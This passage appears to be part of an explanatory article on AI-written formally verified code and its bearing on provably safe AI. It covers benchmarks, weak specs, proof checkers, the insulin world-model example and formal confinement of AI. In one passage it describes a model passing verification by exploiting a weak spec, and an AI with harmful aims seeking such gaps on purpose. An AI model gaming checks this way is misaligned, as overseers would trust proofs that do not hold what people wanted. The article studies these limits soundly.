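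The newest evidence for Verus is about proving existing code correct. VeriContest is a set of 1,007 competition problems in Rust with Verus specs. When it appeared in May 2026, the best model, GPT-5.5, proved 13.95% of the solutions correct in one attempt. In October 2026, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 up to ten attempts at each of the 50 problems with the longest known proofs (*Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*). It proved 49 of them in Verus, 18 on the first attempt. The known proofs had been public since May, so the model may have seen some of them.

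Serbanuta and colleagues also translated all the problems into Lean, where no earlier proofs existed. Claude Opus 5.5 proved all 1,325 of the resulting theorems, at a median cost of $1.20 each. It did not have to write any of the programs. The researchers use the same tool to verify code for customers, so they have an interest in the result, but Lean checked every proof.

### Programs with many functions

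Most tasks in the vericoding benchmark ask for one function, and a typical solution has fewer than 100 lines. Real software consists of many functions that rely on each other. DafnyComp tests part of this difficulty. According to *Re:Form* (2025), a language model assembled the DafnyComp programs from randomly chained functions, so each program's spec has to account for the conditions of all its functions. However, DafnyComp tests a different skill from vericoding, because the model under test has to write specs and proof hints for existing code.

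Li and colleagues built a closer equivalent from 108 open-source libraries, with specifications that link several functions. For example, a program that stores a setting must return the same value when the setting is read later. Their best result in August 2026 was Claude Opus 4.7's 22.2%, less than half the model's score on AlgoVeri.

*Vero* tests agents on 43 Lean projects adapted from real repositories, with 2,705 specs in total. A project counts as solved only if the agent proves every spec in it. In August 2026, GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting solved 27 projects when it had to write both code and proofs, and 25 when the code was given. At its medium setting, it solved 2 and 6 respectively. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 8 and 10. Ten projects were not solved by any agent in either mode.

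GPT-5.5 proved 87.3% of the individual specs. Its failures were concentrated in 16 projects, nine of which had more than ten specs left unproved. If the failures had been spread evenly, it would have completed almost none of the projects, because the chance of proving all 63 specs in an average project would be 0.873^63, or about 0.02%. According to *Vero*, the unproved specs usually depend on a few shared invariants that the agent never found. In the projects that agents completed, about 70% of the proof text consisted of helper lemmas, most of which served several specs.

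The freedom to choose the code helped in some projects and hurt in others. In five cases, an agent replaced a complicated algorithm with a simpler, slower one and proved all 250 specs, up from 201 with the original code. In 17 other cases, an agent completed a project when the code was given but not when it had to write the code itself. Agents usually settled on an implementation early and kept working on the proofs, even when different code might have been easier to verify.

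These scores partly reflect the 90-minute limit per project, since the weaker agents were still writing proofs when time ran out. Newer models have done well on single proofs from existing repositories. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (October 2026) reports that agents with Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each solved all 100 tasks in a subset of VeriSoftBench, a collection of Lean proof tasks. Those tasks also supplied the code, but each required one proof rather than a whole project.

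## What the results suggest for guaranteed safe AI and provably safe software

### Two proposals for provable safety

Max Tegmark, the last author of the benchmark paper, has also proposed that AI developers should have to prove their systems safe. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) call for powerful AI systems that provably satisfy requirements set by people. They consider this the only path that guarantees safe and controlled artificial general intelligence. Even if nobody understands how a system works, people could require it to prove that each action it recommends is safe, and formal "guardrails" would limit which actions can occur.

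David Dalrymple and colleagues, including Tegmark and Omohundro, described a wider family of approaches in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). These approaches have three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which defines mathematically which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which provides a checkable proof that the system meets the safety specification, assuming that the world model is right.

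The guarantee can be quantitative, such as an upper limit on the probability of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that critical infrastructure already has to meet high safety standards, and that AI systems may soon be at least as critical. Above some level of risk or capability, they want developers to be responsible for showing that their systems are safe.

Suppose an AI system controls an insulin pump. A simple world model might be that one unit of insulin lowers blood sugar by at most 50 mg/dl, and the safety specification might be that blood sugar must never fall below 70. Under this model, a controller that never gives more than (current level − 70) / 50 units provably meets the specification. At a level of 170 it gives at most 2 units, which lower the level to 70 at worst. But the proof assumes that the world model is correct. If exercise has made the patient more sensitive and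 each unit lowers the level by 60, then 2 units bring it down to 50, even though the proof is still valid.

Once the world model and the safety specification are in a formal language, writing the controller is a vericoding task. The benchmark measures this step for small programs with given specifications. It does not test whether a language model can write the safety specification or the world model, such as a description of how insulin affects a patient. Its tasks also involve only ordinary programs, and proving properties of a neural network is a different problem.

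Bursuc and colleagues do not name guaranteed safe AI in their paper. The connection comes from the people involved, mainly Tegmark and Quinn Dougherty, who wrote a newsletter about the agenda. It would therefore be wrong to read the benchmark as the authors' test of these proposals.

### Finding proofs and checking them

Vericoding matters to the guaranteed safe AI agenda because proofs are hard to find but easy to check. In the bitstring task, for example, the model has to find the loop invariant, while Dafny only has to check it. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that this makes proof writing one of the best uses of language models. If a model writes an invalid proof, the checker rejects it and the model has to try again.

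Tegmark and Omohundro apply the same reasoning to systems far more capable than today's. They write that no system, however intelligent, can prove a mathematical falsehood. People could therefore let an AI they don't trust search for proofs, provided they trust the proof checker.

Kleppmann responds to worries about the checker by saying that it is a small program that has itself been verified. This description fits proof assistants with a small core, such as Lean, better than Dafny or Verus, which depend on a large SMT solver.

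A weak spec is harder to guard against than a bad proof, because a model can exploit it without proving anything false. The program that returned an empty list for LC0033 came with a valid proof that it met its spec. A more capable model would probably find more of these gaps, and an AI with harmful aims might look for them on purpose. Being able to check proofs easily therefore protects people from bad proofs, but not from their own mistakes in the spec.

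### Proofs about software in use

Since October 2026, several groups have published AI-written proofs about programs that people already use. These programs are much larger than the ones in the benchmark.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), a collaboration with the start-up Theorem, describes the widest effort. Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project for fuzz testing, in which a small test program feeds a library many generated inputs to try to make it fail.

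The researchers turned these tests into formal specifications. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 test programs and took a few weeks. Each proof shows that the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion, for every input under 64 MB. Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean, checked the proofs.

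OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) gives the total as about 180 million lines of proof, or roughly 600,000 per program. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, mentions a billion lines, but the lower figure is more plausible because 239 programs at 600,000 lines each come to about 143 million. Nobody could review that much text by hand, so the proofs are useful only because a machine can check them. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files.

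These guarantees have several limits:

- They cover what the test programs do, so a library may have other bugs.
- They assume a single-threaded program with a fixed memory budget.
- They depend on a mathematical model of Linux and of RISC-V, a processor design much less common than x86.
- Some libraries needed patches before Claude could prove anything about them, and it failed to prove some other targets.

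Choosing "does not crash" as the property also made the work easier to scale, because it means much the same for every program and nobody had to write down what each of the 123 libraries should do. A library that returned an empty result for every input could satisfy this spec unless a test assertion caught it. OpenNET reports one stronger result from the project, a proof that the Linux kernel's zlib compression code conforms to a published standard.

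The restriction to RISC-V may not last. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 30 October 2026) describes a proof covering the complete behaviour of a Linux process that runs an x86 program. Like Anthropic's proofs, it is about the compiled program, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

In November, *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) went beyond the absence of crashes. It describes a Google DeepMind system that proved security properties of the code library behind the messaging app Signal. One is forward secrecy, meaning that an attacker who steals today's keys still cannot read earlier messages. Agents working on their own wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof. People have to trust the roughly 26,000 lines of specs and definitions of processor behavior that the proofs rest on. People guided the agent that wrote the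 specs, and the system accepted a proof only if Lean checked it against the approved spec.

### Writing the specs

Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs get easier to produce, the main difficulty shifts to specs and models. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have a commercial interest in the claim, but independent evidence also supports it.

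Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *VeriContest*, had ten models write specs as well as code and proofs for their competition problems. (Scores differ slightly between versions of the benchmark.) The best model, GPT-5.5, wrote correct code from the description for 97.5% of the problems, a correct spec for 57.2% and a successful proof for 13.8%. It managed the whole task for 6.8%. If success at each step were independent, we would expect about

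0.975 × 0.572 × 0.138 ≈ 7.7%.

Proof was clearly the main obstacle in these May 2026 results, but newer models are much better at proving. A model that could prove everything but wrote specs only as well as GPT-5.5 would still fail the whole task at least 43% of the time.

Newer models may write better specs too. According to a summary by ScienceToStartup, Claude Code wrote arguably valid specs for 98.8% of the problems in CLEVER. The problems are small, well-known functions with clear descriptions, so they are probably among the easiest programs to specify.

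Experts also overlook errors in specs. After people had reviewed the VeriContest specs, Xie and colleagues converted 85% of the postconditions into programs and ran them on deliberately wrong outputs. This exposed 60 postconditions that accepted a wrong output. One problem asks for the first and last position of a number in a sorted list, or [-1,-1] if it is absent. The spec didn't require each position to be either −1 or non-negative, so it accepted [-9,-8]. Xie and colleagues then repaired these specs.

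*VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) checked specs that models had written for 762 tasks in Verus. One task asks for the shortest list in a collection. A model's spec required the result to have the right length but didn't require it to be in the collection, so it accepted [9] for the collection {[1,2], [3]}.

Only 42.3% of the programs that Verus accepted had specs that passed every check on their meaning. This figure probably understates the quality of the specs, because one check tried to prove each spec equivalent to a reference spec, and a failed proof doesn't mean that the two differ. Some of the reference specs also seemed to be wrong. Tests on concrete inputs and outputs rejected 23.6% of the accepted programs. This is a more cautious estimate of how many had faulty specs, but the tests can miss errors that the examples don't cover.

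Another way to look for bad specs is to test the verified programs. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) built a system in which Claude Opus 4.7 writes a spec, code and proof in Dafny, and the Dafny compiler translates the result into Rust. They distinguish whether the verifier accepts a program from whether the spec captures what the user asked for. Hidden tests failed 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs (11.5%) on a set of basic programming tasks, and 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) on LeetCode problems from VeriContest.

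Such failures can come from weak specs, errors in the translation to Rust, or errors in the tests, and Vempaty and colleagues did not separate these causes. A solution can also pass the tests with a wrong spec. Of the 1,316 verified LeetCode solutions that passed, only 535 (40.7%) passed VeriContest's checks on the precondition and postcondition.

*Verified but Vacuous* also reports a much larger, easily misread gap for a different system, designed by Yue Li, Stefan Zetzsche and Siva Somayyajula in 2025, in which a model writes Dafny code that the compiler turns into Python. Vempaty and colleagues rebuilt this system with Claude Opus 4.7 and tested it on HumanEval. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but only 1.9% of the accepted programs had a postcondition that referred to a function or predicate defined in the separate spec file.

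The other 98% of the proofs were not necessarily empty. Of the accepted programs, 94.7% had no postcondition, and for these Dafny still proved basic properties such as termination, but not that the program returns the right result. The model was following the prompt, which contains an example method without a postcondition, followed by test cases. Dafny assumes that these test cases hold during verification and checks them only when the program runs. Most of the code was right, since 92.6% of all attempts passed HumanEval's standard tests.

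The remaining 3.4% had a postcondition that didn't mention anything from the spec file. Such a postcondition can still be meaningful. For example, the check rejects "the result equals 2 × x" if the model writes it directly into the program, but accepts a predicate from the spec file that is always true. The 1.9% therefore mostly reflects how the system's designers arranged its prompts and specs.

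The vericoding benchmark avoids this particular problem because each task supplies the spec, though that spec can itself be weak or badly translated.

Software can detect some of these faults. If the assumptions in a spec contradict each other, they can be used to prove anything, so a proof of the spec is worthless. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a Lean test for this that replaces the statement to prove with an arbitrary claim and reruns the same proof. If the proof still works, the assumptions are probably contradictory. The researchers added the test after a mathematical statement with contradictory assumptions had passed an earlier check of its meaning. They acknowledge that the test is imperfect, and it cannot detect a spec that is consistent but describes the wrong program.

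### Objections and replies

Much software has no spec. Galois, a formal methods company, raises this objection in the blog post *Specifications Don't Exist*. In *Can We Secure AI With Formal Methods?* (2025), Dougherty calls it the elicitation and validation problem, meaning the difficulty of finding out what people want from a system and checking that the spec expresses it. He considers the problem very important and thinks someone should fund an organisation to work on it.

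Andrews and Zhang (2026) write in *Formalizing CPython* that the programming language Python has no precise written definition, and that in practice "Python" means whatever its main implementation, CPython, does. They had Claude Opus 5.5 copy CPython's functions into Lean and prove theorems about them. A second agent had accepted 4,071 functions by November 2026, and the work produced 418 bug reports. Proofs can therefore be useful even without an official spec. But when the code is the only full definition of the language, someone has to judge whether an odd result is a bug.

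Other kinds of software do have specs. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes proofs that cryptographic code meets specs derived from published standards. Partial specs, like Anthropic's ban on crashes, can also prevent serious bugs without describing everything a program should do. Galois also argues, in *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*, that AI can make verification much faster and cheaper. Its two positions are compatible because cheap proofs are most useful where people can say what they want to prove.

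Proposals for guaranteed safe AI face a further problem because they also need a world model. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that formal proofs apply to symbols rather than to the physical world, and that the AI threats people worry about most are too complex to model. Ben Goertzel, quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), had similarly argued earlier that a safety proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories.

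Tegmark and Omohundro take the opposite view, that people can precisely model physical, digital and even social systems. Their claim is plausible for many digital systems, and the recent proofs about compiled programs support it. It is much less convincing for social systems, and none of the vericoding results are relevant to that part of the claim.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes more modest guarantees, which hold only relative to a world model. In the insulin example, the assumption that a unit lowers blood sugar by at most 50 mg/dl is written down, so a doctor can question it and researchers can measure how often it fails. Writing down assumptions helps less when an AI system can affect the world in so many ways that nobody can list all the relevant ones.

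*On Controllability of AI* also suggests that it is probably impossible to prove anything non-trivial about extremely complex systems. The proofs about Signal and the 123 libraries weaken this objection for ordinary software, but not for neural networks. Tegmark and Omohundro partly avoid the objection by requiring proofs about an AI's actions instead of its inner workings, but they still need a world model to determine which actions are safe.

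Dougherty has moved away from the broader proposal without rejecting it. In late 2025 he renamed his newsletter from *Progress in GSAI* to *Can We Secure AI With Formal Methods?* He wrote that he still liked the paper behind the old name but found the agenda "very scifi". He saw more value in fairly easy and uncontroversial work that nobody would otherwise do. He also disliked the word "guarantee" because it doesn't suggest a "swiss cheese" approach, in which several imperfect layers of protection cover each other's gaps.

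Dougherty now focuses on using formal methods to confine AI systems. The newsletter discusses one relevant program, NOVA, which BlueRock specified and proved correct. NOVA is a hypervisor, meaning it runs virtual machines and keeps them separate. A spec for a hypervisor can be about memory and access rights, so it needs a much simpler world model than a spec for an AI's effects on society. But the spec can still omit relevant parts of the world. Dougherty's example is a side-channel attack, in which someone extracts secrets from physical traces such as running time or power use. If the spec does not cover those traces, a correct proof will not prevent the attack.
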